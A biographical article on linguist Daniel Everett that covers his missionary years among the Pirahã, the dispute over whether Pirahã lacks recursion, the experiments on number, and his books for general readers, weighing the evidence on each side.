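# Daniel L. Everett: his career, his research on the Pirahã language and his books

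## From missionary to linguist: the first years with the Pirahã and the degrees at Unicamp, 1975 to 1988

Daniel L. Everett (born 1951) is an American linguist and author. He went to the Brazilian Amazon in the late 1970s as a missionary to translate the Bible for the Pirahã, an Indigenous people, and later became an atheist and a professor. He is best known for claiming that the Pirahã language lacks recursion, a property that some linguists had thought every language must have. He has taught in Brazil, Britain and the United States, and has been Trustee Professor of Cognitive Sciences at Bentley University in Massachusetts since 2018.

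The Pirahã live along the Maici River in the state of Amazonas, where they fish, hunt and gather. Colapinto (2007) put their number at about 350 in *The Interpreter*, his New Yorker profile of Everett; by 2024 it had reached about 900. Their language has no living relative. It has only eight consonants and three vowels, but the pitch, stress and length of its syllables carry so much information that speakers can leave out the consonants and vowels and whistle or hum a conversation. The Pirahã call their language "straight head" and every foreign language "crooked head". When Everett arrived, hardly any of them spoke another language.

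The Summer Institute of Linguistics, now SIL International (SIL), sent Everett to the Pirahã. SIL trains missionaries in field linguistics so that they can translate the Bible, often into unwritten languages. They live among the speakers, sometimes for years. Thomas (2020) notes in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* that they also publish grammars, dictionaries and descriptions of local culture. Although their purpose is different, SIL missionaries do much of the same work as academic linguists.

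Universal grammar is Noam Chomsky's term for the theory of the inborn human capacity for language. People also use it loosely for the features that all languages share. Chomsky started from the fact that children produce grammatical sentences they have never heard. Imitation and reward therefore cannot fully explain how children learn language, and he concluded that the brain comes equipped for it.

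Recursion means placing a phrase or sentence inside another of the same kind. In "Mary said that John left", the sentence "John left" is inside a larger sentence. English speakers can repeat this step, as in "Bill thinks that Mary said that John left", and a language whose grammar sets no limit on the repetition has no longest sentence.

### The Pirahã assignment

Everett received his diploma from the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago in 1975. He had become a Christian at seventeen and wanted to be a missionary. Linguistics was a means to that end, and he told Colapinto that he had wanted "as little formal linguistic theory as I could get by with". In 1976 he and his wife, Keren, enrolled with SIL. The training in Chiapas, Mexico, included fifty-mile hikes and several days alone in the jungle with matches, water, a rope, a machete and a flashlight. It also included lessons in translation,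 for which he turned out to have a gift.

SIL gave Everett a difficult assignment. Its missionaries had worked with the Pirahã since 1959. The first couple, Arlo and Vi Heinrichs, needed two years before they could attempt a Bible story. They told one man the story of the Prodigal Son, and he found it interesting but nothing more. Steve and Linda Sheldon replaced them in 1967 and stayed for ten years. Steve Sheldon repeatedly told SIL's consultants that Pirahã seemed to lack some feature that languages normally have. By his account, they usually replied that it must be there and he should "just look a little harder". Everett had much the same exchange with academic linguists decades later.

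Heinrichs translated his story, though haltingly, and Sheldon earned a master's degree in linguistics during his years there, but neither missionary couple mastered the language. In a 2009 speech to the Freedom From Religion Foundation, Everett said that the two teams had "absolutely no results whatsoever" in religious terms. In October 1977 SIL brought the Everetts to Brazil, first to Belém to learn Portuguese and then, about a year later by Colapinto's account, to a village at the mouth of the Maici.

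### Monolingual fieldwork

Monolingual fieldwork means learning and describing a language by using only that language with its speakers, without an interpreter or a shared second language. Thomas distinguishes it from ordinary fieldwork by who does the translating. Usually a bilingual speaker hears a sentence in English or Portuguese and gives the equivalent, but in monolingual work the linguist has to find the equivalent alone. Some linguists choose to work this way as a discipline, but Everett had no alternative among the Pirahã.

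He learned the technique from Kenneth Pike, SIL's president and a linguist at the University of Michigan, who used to demonstrate it on stage with a language he didn't know. In rough outline, the linguist holds up a stick and looks expectant. When the speaker says something, the linguist repeats it aloud, writes it down in phonetic script and puts "stick" beside it as a guess. The linguist then holds up two sticks, and whatever changes in the answer probably has to do with number.

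Then the linguist drops the stick. The part of the speaker's description that was also used when the stick lay still is presumably the noun, and the new part is presumably the verb. If a leaf falls instead, the supposed verb should stay and the word for "leaf" should replace the noun. The linguist now has a first sentence and knows whether the verb comes before or after its subject. Acting out "I hit you" adds an object. In a demonstration filmed in 1977, Pike got about this far in twenty minutes with a language that turned out to be Javanese.

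In his 2009 speech, Everett gave a real example from Pirahã. He looked at the ground and got the word *bigí*. (In his spelling, an accent marks high pitch and x stands for a catch in the throat.) For wet ground he got *bigí xihoíi*. The two answers suggest that *bigí* is a noun meaning "ground" and *xihoíi* means "wet", which gives a first sentence, "The ground is wet."

Then he looked up and asked for the word for sky. The answer was again *bigí*, and a cloudy sky was *bigí xihoíi*, so the word could not mean exactly "ground" or "sky". He eventually concluded that the Pirahã picture the universe in layers, and that *bigí* means either of the two barriers, ground and sky, around the layer where people live. He would probably have missed this if an interpreter had simply translated the word as "ground".

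Gestures can mislead too. During his visit, Colapinto tried to explain insect repellent to an older Pirahã man by weaving his pinched fingers through the air, buzzing, and slapping his arm where they landed. The man concluded that Colapinto had hit himself and, after a second attempt, that a plane had landed on Colapinto's arm. Thomas similarly notes that Pike assumed the other person would read his gestures correctly.

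Everett has argued for the method ever since. He says that working through an intermediary language distorts the data, whereas a linguist who has to learn to speak the language encounters its sounds, grammar and everyday use together and can see how they are connected. The learner is also clumsy and dependent, which puts the speakers in charge instead of the linguist. The drawbacks are that the method takes longer, an extra six months by his own estimate, and that people may simplify their speech for a foreigner.

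Most field linguists today agree that speaking the language helps, but they don't insist on using only that language. R. M. W. Dixon objects to asking speakers for particular constructions at all and wants linguists to collect natural speech instead. Everett did ask for particular constructions, such as relative clauses, in daily language sessions, but he also hunted, fished and farmed with the Pirahã and walked around the village to try out what he had just learned.

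Work of this kind is also very hard to check, which matters a good deal for what came later. When only a handful of outsiders speak a language, and its speakers cannot discuss the analysis in any other, researchers depend heavily on one person's glosses.

### Unicamp and MIT

Everett might have remained a Bible translator if SIL had not lost its contract with the Brazilian government to work in the Amazon. The government would let him and his wife go on living on tribal land only if they could show that they were linguists recording an endangered language, so SIL urged them both to take up graduate study at Unicamp, the State University of Campinas, in south-eastern Brazil. Colapinto dates this to the autumn of 1978, within months of the family's move to the village, so Everett must have learned much of his Pirahã while also studying linguistic theory.

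Everett had enrolled at Unicamp, in effect, to get a residence permit. There he discovered Chomsky's work, and he described the discovery to Colapinto as "another conversion experience". Until then he had been doing linguistics at what he called a fairly low level of rigour, and Chomsky's work looked to him like science.

His master's thesis, *Aspectos da Fonologia do Pirahã* ("Aspects of the Phonology of Pirahã"), dates from 1979, and he received the degree in 1980. The thesis describes the language's sound system, including how speakers form individual sounds and how they use tone, stress and intonation. The Pirahã words for "friend" and "enemy" differ only in the pitch of one syllable, so a linguist cannot reliably tell words apart or analyse sentences without first working out the tones.

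Everett intended his 1983 doctoral thesis, *A Língua Pirahã e a Teoria da Sintaxe* ("The Pirahã Language and the Theory of Syntax"), as a strict Chomskyan analysis of Pirahã sentences. In such an analysis, the linguist assumes that a sentence is a hierarchy of phrases, draws that hierarchy as a branching tree, and tries to explain the language's word order and other patterns with principles that the theory proposes for all languages. Unicamp's press published the thesis in 1992 as a 400-page book.

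Thomas places Everett's work in a line of research that began in the 1960s, in which linguists took up little-studied languages mainly to find out whether Chomsky's theory could be extended to them. Everett collected his data using Pike's methods but analysed them using Chomsky's theory, not Pike's own theory of grammar.

Everett told Colapinto that he could not explain the gaps in his analysis at the time. "I knew I was leaving out a lot of stuff", he said. He was speaking more than twenty years later, in the middle of a public quarrel with Chomsky's followers, so this is weak evidence of what he thought in 1983. His early writings are firmer evidence. He had already reported in them that Pirahã does not stack possessors as English does in "Tom's uncle's car", though he did not yet see this as a problem for universal grammar.

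His record over the next few years doesn't suggest that he doubted Chomsky's theories. He taught at Unicamp as an assistant professor from 1983 to 1986 and spent the 1984–85 academic year as a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in an office next to Chomsky's. According to his *Curriculum Vitae of Daniel L. Everett*, the American Council of Learned Societies gave him $8,500 in 1984 for work on Chomskyan syntax, and the National Science Foundation gave him $20,000 to study Amazonian languages. He found Chomsky brilliant and withering: the one question a speaker hoped nobody would ask "was always the first thing Chomsky would ask".

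In 1985 he published a book in Portuguese on the development of Chomsky's theory, and in 1986 he coordinated the teaching of generative grammar, the school of linguistics that Chomsky founded, in Brazilian graduate programmes. Judging by the written record, he began to doubt universal grammar after he had begun to doubt God.

Everett stayed involved with the mission throughout these years. He became an international consultant to SIL in 1984, and from 1986 to 1988 he was its linguistic coordinator in Porto Velho, a city about two hundred miles from the Pirahã. In 1987 he ran a field course in the rain forest with a Unicamp grant. In 1985 he had received a small grant towards identifying the Pirahã reservation, and he says that he helped to demarcate its 300,000 hectares. He left for the University of Pittsburgh in 1988.

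Sources differ on how long Everett lived in the Pirahã villages. He gives over seven years in his 2025 CV and "some eight years" in the biography on his website, *Daniel Everett*, while Bentley University gives a total of ten, spread over three decades. Truth or Fiction's *Daniel Everett and the Amazonian Tribe that 'Deconverted' Him*, which relies on a 2008 Guardian article, reports that he lived there for all of 1980 and then for at least four months a year over two decades. That adds up to about seven years and eight months, not counting any time there before 1980. Seven to eight years therefore looks about right, and ten is possible only if many of the later stays lasted well over four months.

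### The loss of his faith

Everett arrived looking for what missionaries call a redemptive analogy, something God has put in a people's culture to prepare them for the gospel. The model was a story the missionary Don Richardson told about New Guinea. In it, his listeners first admired Judas as a clever trickster, but began to convert after he presented Jesus as God's "peace child", like the baby that warring groups handed over to seal a truce.

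Everett found no opening for his missionary message among the Pirahã, who, as he describes it, expect a speaker to talk about things that he or someone he has known has witnessed. Some men asked him whether Jesus was brown like them or white like him. He admitted that he had never seen Jesus, that his father had not either, and that he knew nobody who had. They asked why, then, he was telling them about this man. Later he translated the Gospel of Mark and paid a Pirahã man to record it. The listeners understood the recording well enough to ask questions, but they recognised the man's voice and said that he did not believe the story and had never seen Jesus either.

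He has given different reasons for what followed. In *Dan Everett* (Finn 2023), he stressed this demand for evidence and the contentment of the Pirahã, who did not seem to need saving from anything, and added that the Christians he knew lived no better lives. He told Colapinto about reading philosophy and making friends who were not Christians. Patrick Barkham's Guardian article, *The power of speech* (2008), adds coercion as a reason. Soon after Everett arrived, some Pirahã came close to killing him because he had been telling river traders not to give them whisky, and he came to see his religion as coercive in the same way. These reasons are compatible, but only some of them concern the Pirahã. The popular version, in which a tribe "deconverted" its missionary, omits his reading of philosophy and his non-Christian friends.

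The dates are harder to reconcile, even though they all seem to go back to Everett himself. In *Daniel Everett*, an interview about the origin of language, he says that he admitted to himself in about 1982 that he was no longer a Christian, and told his family in 2002. Barkham has him privately without faith by 1985. To Finn he described a process that began in the early 1980s and took about twenty years. And according to Colapinto he went back to missionary work in 1999, partly in the hope of reviving his belief, translated the Gospel of Luke, and only then declared himself an atheist. (Barkham puts the Luke translation before 1985. The CV lists only Mark.)

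Everett's deconversion probably has no single date. He told Finn that whenever he doubted, he tried very hard not to, and after twenty years of this he could honestly give several dates for it.

Everett's public career continued unchanged after he stopped believing. The Pirahã translation of Mark, *Baako-Kasi*, came out in Brazil in 1986, about four years after the earliest date he gives for losing his faith, and he took up the SIL post in Porto Velho the same year. He has said he carried on because his wife and children were believers and his "entire income and professional standing" depended on his being a missionary and a pastor. He says that once he had the job at Pittsburgh, he realised he no longer needed to pretend. He remained a consultant to SIL until 2001.

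## Pittsburgh, Manchester and Illinois State, and the dispute over Pirahã grammar

Everett worked at the University of Pittsburgh from 1988 to 1999 and chaired its linguistics department from 1989. In 2001, after his last period of missionary work, he moved to the University of Manchester, where he became professor of phonetics and phonology, the study of speech sounds. He was a visiting scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig in 2005 and 2006 and then chaired the Department of Languages, Literatures, and Cultures at Illinois State University until 2010.

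Everett has worked on many languages besides Pirahã. In *Recursion and Human Thought*, an essay for the website Edge, Everett (2007) counted 24 Amazonian languages that he had worked on. In 1997 he and Barbara Kern published a 540-page grammar of Wari', a language of western Brazil. He says he was the first to recognise Oro Win, which had three living speakers, as a separate language. In 2000 Donna Popky, whose master's thesis he advised, used his data to write what he calls the only study of Oro Win.

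Everett's lecture titles suggest that he broke with Chomsky in 1998 or 1999, though titles are weak evidence. According to his CV, he spoke in 1997 at Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science on "Why Attacks on Universal Grammar Fail", and in 1998 he gave a lecture with nearly the same title in Florida. In 1999 he spoke in the Pittsburgh series again, this time on "The Shrinking Chomskyan Corner". By 2001 he was presenting Role and Reference Grammar, a theory that explains sentence structure largely by meaning and use, as an alternative to universal grammar.

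In a later blog post, Everett recalled telling Chomsky in 1984 that Pirahã might lack embedding, then waiting 21 years to publish the claim. But the description of Pirahã he published in 1986 included embedded clauses. He may well have noticed the problem in 1984, but he evidently took a long time to turn it into an argument against the theory.

### The 2005 paper

Everett (2005) made that argument in *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã*, published in the journal *Current Anthropology*. He wrote that the language lacks numbers, words such as "all" and "most", colour terms, a perfect tense (as in "I have eaten") and embedding, which he and his critics later mostly called recursion. He added that the Pirahã have no creation myths or fiction of their own, draw only crude stick figures, and remember nothing from more than two generations back. In 1995 he spent four weeks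 on the genealogy of one village and found nobody who could name their great-grandparents.

Everett traced all of this to one cultural value, the immediacy of experience principle. The Pirahã, he proposed, talk only about what the speaker has seen or what a living person has reported seeing. As evidence that they care about this boundary, he cited the word *xibipío*. They use it when a boat comes into sight and when it disappears round a bend, and they use a form of it for a flickering match. He concluded that the word describes things passing into or out of experience.

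Whether Pirahã lacks some of these features depends on what one counts. Steve Sheldon had recorded four colour terms that all 25 of his speakers used. Everett analysed them as phrases, translating the term for "black" as "blood is dirty", and concluded that Pirahã has no colour words. Paul Kay, an authority on colour vocabulary, objected that a phrase people regularly use for a colour is a colour term.

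The linguist Anna Wierzbicka complained that glossing the Pirahã expression for "we" as "my bigness" was like claiming that English "understand" means "stand under". In *Pirahã Exceptionality*, Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) supported her with an example from Everett's own earlier work. He had reported that the Pirahã word for a saw is literally "toucan beak", and that most speakers were surprised and amused when he pointed this out.

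### Experiments on number

The claim about numbers is the best tested. Everett's first evidence came from evening counting classes, which the Pirahã asked for in 1980 because they wanted to know whether traders were cheating them. After eight months, nobody could count to ten in Portuguese. This result has several possible explanations, though. When the literacy classes held in the same period ended, the Pirahã said they had come because it was fun to be together and Everett made popcorn.

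Peter Gordon, a psychologist who had shared a small research grant with Everett at Pittsburgh, published an experiment on how the Pirahã match quantities in *Science* in 2004. He laid out up to ten objects, such as batteries or nuts, and asked seven Pirahã adults to match the quantity. They matched two or three objects reliably but made larger errors as the quantities grew. Gordon took the words *hói* and *hoí* to mean roughly "one" and "two".

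In 2008 Michael Frank, Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson corrected Gordon on two points. They asked speakers to describe a group of objects as it grew from one to ten and as it shrank from ten to one. When the group was shrinking, speakers also used *hói* for three or four objects, so the word cannot mean "one" and instead means something like "a small amount". The team then repeated Gordon's matching tasks. The Pirahã matched even large quantities exactly when they could see the objects, but made mistakes when they had to remember them. Frank and his colleagues concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of quantities, and that people without them can still perceive that two sets are the same size.

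The evidence that Pirahã has no exact number words is therefore strong, but neither experiment bears on why it has none. The 2008 team was also not independent of Everett, who co-wrote the paper and whose CV lists Gibson among the doctoral students he advised, with a Carnegie Mellon thesis of 1991.

### From culture to grammar

Everett gets from the principle to the absence of recursion in two steps:

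1. Because the culture restricts talk to immediate experience, each utterance reports only one event.
2. Embedding would put more information into an utterance than this limit allows, so the grammar does without it.

The Pirahã can still express the same thoughts by spreading them over several sentences. For "John's brother's house" they have to say the equivalent of "John has a brother. This brother has a house."

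Nevins and his co-authors, who worked at Harvard, MIT and universities in Brasília and Boston, reject both steps. A man who hears his neighbour announce a boat might report, "He said that a boat is coming." The man witnessed the remark, and the neighbour, who is alive, saw the boat. The sentence stays within immediate experience but contains two events, so step 1 fails. Step 2 fails because "Mary's brother's canoe has a hole" has one possessor inside another but describes only one situation.

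Everett also explains the restriction on possessors by saying that every Pirahã knows every other, so one possessor is always enough to identify somebody. Nevins and colleagues reply that "Kó'oí's son" should then be unnecessary too, since everybody already knows the son.

They also point out that German has much the same restriction, though Germans talk freely about things nobody alive has seen. A German can say *Hansens Auto* ("Hans's car") but not *Hansens Autos Motor* ("Hans's car's engine"), and seven of the ten German speakers they asked also rejected "Peter's father's car" in this form.

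Everett (2009), in *Pirahã culture and grammar*, answered that his argument runs only from culture to grammar, so German may lack the construction for some other reason. That is a reasonable reply, but the German example still weakens his argument. He had argued that without a cultural cause, the gaps in Pirahã would be a string of coincidences. The more of these gaps European languages share, the less there is for culture to explain. He did predict, as a test, that peoples who rank the same values in the same way should have similar grammars. But his sample is one people and one language, so the causal claim is a conjecture.

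### The arrow-making sentence

Whether Pirahã has embedding at all is a separate question. Both sides analyse this sentence, which means "He really knows how to make arrows":

| *hi* | *obáaxáí* | *kahaí* | *kaisai* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| he | sees/knows well | arrow | make + *-sai* |

In his 1983 thesis and its 1986 English version, Everett treated "arrow make" as a clause inside the larger sentence, the object of "know", so on this analysis Pirahã has embedding. He took *-sai* to be a nominaliser, an ending that turns a verb into something like a noun, as "-ing" does in "arrow-making".

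In 2005 he kept the nominaliser in his analysis but dropped the embedding. He now argued that the speaker puts two pieces side by side, "He sees well" and "arrow-making". His main reason was that a Pirahã object normally comes before the verb, whereas "arrow-making" comes after it.

Nevins and colleagues preferred the old analysis. The word order did not persuade them otherwise, because German has the same pattern. A German object usually comes before the main verb, as in "Hans has the children seen", but a whole clause comes after it, as in "Hans said that he the children seen has". Hindi follows this pattern too. They also noted that, by Everett's own description, a verb with *-sai* cannot show tense or aspect. Verbs in embedded clauses often lack such marking.

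In *Cultural Constraints on Grammar in Pirahã* (2007), Everett replied to an early version of their paper, and the journal *Language* gave nearly half of its June 2009 issue to the dispute. By then he had a third analysis. He thought *-sai* marked old information, something the speakers were already talking about, and no longer considered it a nominaliser. It can appear on both halves of the arrow sentence or on neither. It can also follow a verb with other endings, or even a person's name.

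Everett blamed his earlier mistake on eliciting single sentences instead of studying how people talk. He had also spent 21 months with the Pirahã before the thesis and 53 months since. (That makes 74 months, a little over six years, and a count in months is probably more reliable than the rounder figures he gives elsewhere.)

His critics replied that *-sai* could have both functions, just as English "that" points to something known in "that arrow" and introduces a clause in "I know that he left". They also found a sentence in the 1986 description that is harder for Everett to explain, *hi ti xapisai xogihiaba* (word for word "he, I go, want-not"), which means "He doesn't want me to go". The clause "I go" stands between "he" and "want", which could not happen if the speaker were placing two separate sentences side by side. However, it is the only published example of its kind, and it dates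 from the period when Everett says he relied too much on elicited sentences.

The published examples don't settle the dispute. The old analysis explains the arrow sentence at least as well as the later ones do. The claim about old information rests largely on examples that only a few outsiders can judge. Everett conceded in 2009 that he had not provided "absolutely conclusive evidence" that Pirahã lacks recursion.

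### What a language without recursion would refute

In 2002, Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion might be the only part of the language faculty that is unique to humans and to language. Everett took this to imply that every language has recursion and that a single exception would refute the hypothesis.

Nevins and colleagues answer that Everett means the wrong kind of recursion. In Chomsky's recent work the basic operation is Merge, which joins two units into a phrase and can then join that phrase to something else. Any sentence of more than two words requires Merge to apply to its own output, and Pirahã has many such sentences. By this definition Pirahã is not a counterexample to the 2002 proposal, but practically no language that anyone is likely to find would be one either.

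Chomsky, writing with Fitch and Hauser in 2005, gave another answer, that the language faculty is a toolkit and a language need not use every tool in it. Everett objects that if one language can lack recursion, then in principle all of them could, and recursion can hardly be the essential property of language.

This counts against the idea that recursion is essential to every language, but not against the idea that people are born with the capacity for it. If Pirahã children raised among Portuguese speakers could not learn to embed clauses, that would be evidence against an inborn capacity, but Everett doesn't suggest that this would happen. He finds recursion in Pirahã stories, where one idea sits inside another, and thinks it belongs to human intelligence in general. So both sides agree that the Pirahã have the capacity but disagree about whether it is specific to language, and a missing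 construction in Pirahã grammar cannot decide that.

### The corpus and later evidence

To study how the Pirahã actually talk, Futrell, Stearns and colleagues assembled 17 stories, 13 from Sheldon and 4 from Everett, for *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* (2016). The stories contain 1,149 sentences and 6,830 words. The researchers searched them for clauses inside clauses, possessors inside possessors, and phrases joined by "and" or "or".

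Embedding was hard to distinguish from two separate sentences that are related in meaning. "John went to jail because he drove drunk" has embedding, since the words "because he drove drunk" cannot stand alone. "John drove drunk. That's why he went to jail" has none, since each part can stand alone. By this standard, Futrell and colleagues found no unambiguous case of recursive embedding.

The original transcriptions had 745 sentences, but Everett's newer analysis divides the same stories into 1,149, which reduces the average length from about nine words to six. Cutting a text into shorter sentences can remove embedding, and Everett, a co-author, decided where to make the cuts. The team published both divisions and the whole corpus so that others can check them. They called their analysis preliminary and said that no finite collection of sentences could fully answer the question.

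Gibson, the senior author, was not committed to the result in advance. In 2012 he had said that the "suggestive evidence" was against Everett's claim (The Wilson Quarterly, 2012). A similar collection of English stories would contain many embedded clauses, so the corpus is decent evidence that embedding in Pirahã is rare or hard to recognise, and weaker evidence that the grammar forbids it.

Uli Sauerland, a linguist in Berlin, has found evidence for embedded clauses in Pirahã. In an experiment published in 2018, he tested how Pirahã speakers understand reports of false statements. If "he said" and the statement that follows were independent assertions, listeners should reject the whole when the statement is false. Sauerland concluded that they treat the statement as part of the report, as they would an embedded clause. But listeners can do the same with separate sentences. Someone who hears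 "John told me something. The moon is made of cheese" need not think the speaker believes it. In 2019 Everett and Gibson reviewed the volume containing Sauerland's study, and in 2020 they published "Semantics requires knowledge of meaning", a reply to further work by Rodrigues.

### The quarrel, and access to the Pirahã

The dispute became personal. Chomsky called Everett a charlatan in the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. Everett says in a blog post, *Who's afraid of the big bad Wolfe*, that Chomsky confirmed the remark by email. They ended the exchange by each telling the other that he should be ashamed of himself. The post's title refers to Tom Wolfe, who wrote a book about the dispute. In March 2012 the *Chronicle of Higher Education* and the *New York Times* ran articles on the quarrel a day apart. Language Log's *Squabble* remarked on how unusual it was for the public to take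 an interest in the syntax of an obscure language.

The *Chronicle* article quoted in Language Hat's *Everett v Chomsky* also reported that Everett could no longer visit the Pirahã. According to Everett, a source told him by phone in 2007 that Rodrigues had sent a letter to FUNAI, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs. He had heard that the letter accused him of racism. He then learned that FUNAI would not let him go back, and by 2012 he still had not.

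This account comes only from Everett, not from Rodrigues or FUNAI, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that a letter caused the refusal. The date is also uncertain. Everett's CV lists thirty-two years of contact with the Pirahã, which would run from 1977 to 2009, and Futrell and colleagues date his recordings of the stories to between 1980 and 2009.

FUNAI has since built a permanent post among the Pirahã, with several concrete and wooden buildings, according to *A beginning data base of the Piraha language* (2023), a proposal to digitise the field records. The records go back more than fifty years, and very little is in a form other researchers can use.

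## The books for general readers

Most people who have heard of Everett know him from four books he published between 2008 and 2017, rather than from his papers on Pirahã grammar. He wrote three of them for general readers. *Dark Matter of the Mind*, from the University of Chicago Press, is more academic. Over the four books, the subject widens from one Amazonian people to the whole history of human speech, and there is less evidence for the broader claims.

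### *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* (2008)

Everett describes *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* (2008) as part ethnography, part linguistics and part autobiography. Its central argument, which he had made in 2005, is that Pirahã culture shapes Pirahã grammar. He combines it with the story of his family's life in the jungle and the loss of his faith. This makes his reasoning easy to follow but doesn't add much evidence, because he is the only source for most of the conversations he reports.

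The title *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* is something the Pirahã say when they leave Everett's hut for the night. They mean it partly as practical advice, since a sound sleeper is easy prey. They also believe that people harden themselves by sleeping less.

The prologue of *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* describes a Saturday morning in August 1980. Shouting woke Everett, and he found a crowd of Pirahãs on the river bank, staring at a beach about a hundred yards away. His main language teacher, Kóhoi, told him that Xigagaí, a being who lives above the clouds, was standing there and threatening to kill them if they went into the jungle. Everett saw only sand, and neither he nor the Pirahãs could have convinced the other.

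The scene complicates the popular picture of the Pirahã as natural sceptics. They dismissed Jesus because nobody had met him, but they said they had seen a spirit themselves. The immediacy of experience principle evidently limits talk to what people believe they have experienced, which a visitor may dispute.

Nick Enfield, a linguist at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, made the most useful objection to this principle. In *Language, culture, and mind* (2013), a review of Everett's next book, he asked whether the principle describes what the Pirahã do or only what they say people should do. The objection applies equally to this book. If a hunter comes home badly injured and tells his story, Everett's 2005 wording allows others to repeat it, since the hunter is alive and saw what happened, but then the principle forbids rather little. Enfield wanted a large collection of recorded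 everyday conversation to settle the matter. The corpus that Everett and his colleagues published in 2016 contains stories, so it doesn't provide this.

The book was a popular success. BBC Radio 4 made it a Book of the Week, the American broadcaster NPR put it among the best books of 2009, and Everett's CV lists translations into 13 languages. The Brazilian edition came out only in 2024. Bower, reviewing the book for *Science News*, praised its straightforward writing and remarked that the Pirahã had transformed the missionary, "not vice versa". A reviewer in *Science*, quoted by Penguin Random House, thought the book might bring the "furor of linguistics" to people who would otherwise never see it.

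### *Language: The Cultural Tool* (2012)

Everett wrote *Language* (2012) to show that language comes from culture and not from an inborn universal grammar. In a comparison that Kirkus Reviews picked out, he says people acquire language much as they acquire a bow and arrow. He means literally that people invented language. As Enfield explains the idea, the first speakers already had all the mental abilities they needed, but they had no languages. Once people had the idea of language, particular languages could develop, and they have kept changing since.

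Enfield compares this with sword-fighting. A swordsman depends on hands, eyes and coordination, which all evolved, but not specifically for fighting with swords. In Everett's account, children learn language with their general intelligence, motivated by what he calls an "interactional or social instinct", an idea he takes from Aristotle. He argues that languages resemble one another because people everywhere have similar brains and similar things to communicate.

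Defenders of universal grammar point out that parts of the adult brain specialise in language. Philosophy Now's *Language The Cultural Tool by Daniel Everett* quotes Everett's answer that all knowledge is in the brain, and that the tissue holding it is "in some sense" specialised for it. This is a good answer, because literate adults have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, and writing is far too recent for that patch to have evolved for reading.

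The book is weaker on culture, which is supposed to provide the explanation. Everett defines a culture by its values and how people rank them. For example, he compares Ohio factory workers with *caboclos*, people of mostly Indigenous descent who live along the Amazon and its tributaries. He says both groups value hard work and good meals and think it bad to be overweight, but the factory workers rank good meals above staying slim, while the caboclos do the reverse. Enfield objected that Everett gives no data on either group's weight and doesn't explain how a ranking turns into behaviour.

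Enfield also objected to how Everett infers values from words. Everett thought it culturally significant that Wari' has one word for "wife" and "vagina". Enfield replied that the word's basic meaning is "hole" and that speakers today may simply learn two separate meanings. Wierzbicka had responded similarly to Everett's Pirahã glosses.

Another problem is that Everett often writes as if speakers choose the features of their language. He says, for instance, that the Pirahã "choose" how to use whistled speech. Enfield replied that no Pirahã child decides whether the language has whistled speech. Individuals do change languages, but mostly as a side effect of what they do. The "-ward" in "homeward" comes from an ancient verb meaning "to turn". Over the centuries, speakers saving effort wore it down into a suffix without trying to create one.

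These criticisms are significant because Enfield agrees with Everett that an inborn grammar is unnecessary. He thinks the better explanation is social abilities that are highly developed in humans, such as trust, shared intentions and keeping track of what others believe. Many animals want company, so a desire to communicate cannot be enough to explain language.

Enfield also insists that the vocal tract evolved under pressure from language. If so, a baby born when people first invented language and brought up today could learn a sign language perfectly but could not learn to speak English. In *Cognition, communication, and readiness for language*, Jens Allwood (2012), a linguist in Gothenburg, found Everett's case against inborn syntax "very convincing" but similarly questioned whether it rules out a broader biological readiness for language. It doesn't, and Everett goes beyond his evidence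 when he denies that language is an instinct of any kind.

*Is Language a Tool*, a review in First Things, raised the more philosophical objection that people would already need language in order to invent it. It also asked what problem a joke or a love song solves. The first objection is easier to answer. Everett points out in his 2017 book that no one person invents anything, and that Edison's light bulb depended on nearly two centuries of earlier work on electricity. A community could likewise build up a language bit by bit.

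Everett replied to Enfield in the same journal with a four-page comment, *The state of whose art?* (2013). The title comes from Enfield's charge that the book did not represent the state of the art. The philosopher Patricia Churchland called the book a masterpiece, while Publishers Weekly found it "unfocused but stimulating".

### *Dark Matter of the Mind* (2016)

*Dark Matter of the Mind* is Everett's longer account of how people absorb their culture. Dark matter is his name for the unspoken knowledge, values and habits of thought they acquire this way. People could put some of it into words but never need to, and they cannot express other parts of it at all.

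Everett (2017), in *How Language Began*, illustrates the idea with a conversation he recorded in 1991 between two speakers of Banawá, another Amazonian language. One of them began by proposing that they talk in their own language, which they were already doing. He meant that they would avoid Portuguese for Everett's benefit. He then suggested remembering "how things were a long time ago", and his friend knew which things and roughly how long ago. An outsider who knew only what the words meant would have missed both points.

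Objects carry dark matter too. Among the Pirahã, only men use the hunting bow, but a man's wife makes the string, so the finished bow stands for their marriage. *Semiotics and the origin of language in the Lower Palaeolithic* (2021), which Everett wrote with Lawrence Barham, an archaeologist at the University of Liverpool, takes this example from the 2016 book. Barham and Everett also apply the idea to reasoning. They think Western archaeologists have absorbed the assumption that a tool exists to do a job, and so tend to look for symbols only in things without an obvious use, such as burials and cave art.

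The best evidence that culture affects perception comes from an experiment that Everett published with Jennifer Yoon and others in 2014. The team reduced photographs to patches of pure black and white. Such pictures usually look meaningless at first, but American adults recognise the subject almost automatically once they have seen the original photograph. Pirahã adults, who had seen few pictures of any kind, often failed to recognise it even after seeing the original. The story of Xigagaí is weaker evidence, because Everett and the Pirahã may have seen the same thing and interpreted it differently.

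Everett concludes that there is no fixed human nature, or at least none that gives people ready-made ideas or knowledge. The picture experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It shows that practice with pictures changes what people see in them, as one would expect if all humans share a visual system that learns from experience. The number experiments also suggest that people share an ability despite a cultural difference, since the Pirahã could match quantities they had no words for.

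Everett's own theory depends on such abilities. He explains the similarities between languages partly by "common information-processing solutions", and people's wish to talk by a social instinct. His more modest claim, that people learn much of what they take to be natural, is still defensible. Enfield's complaint still applies, because Everett kept ranked values in his definition of culture.

### *How Language Began* (2017)

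Everett argues that *Homo erectus*, an early human species that appeared nearly two million years ago, had language, and that people have been talking for about 60,000 generations, which may mean over 1.5 million years. Few linguists think that *Homo erectus* had language, and many deny it.

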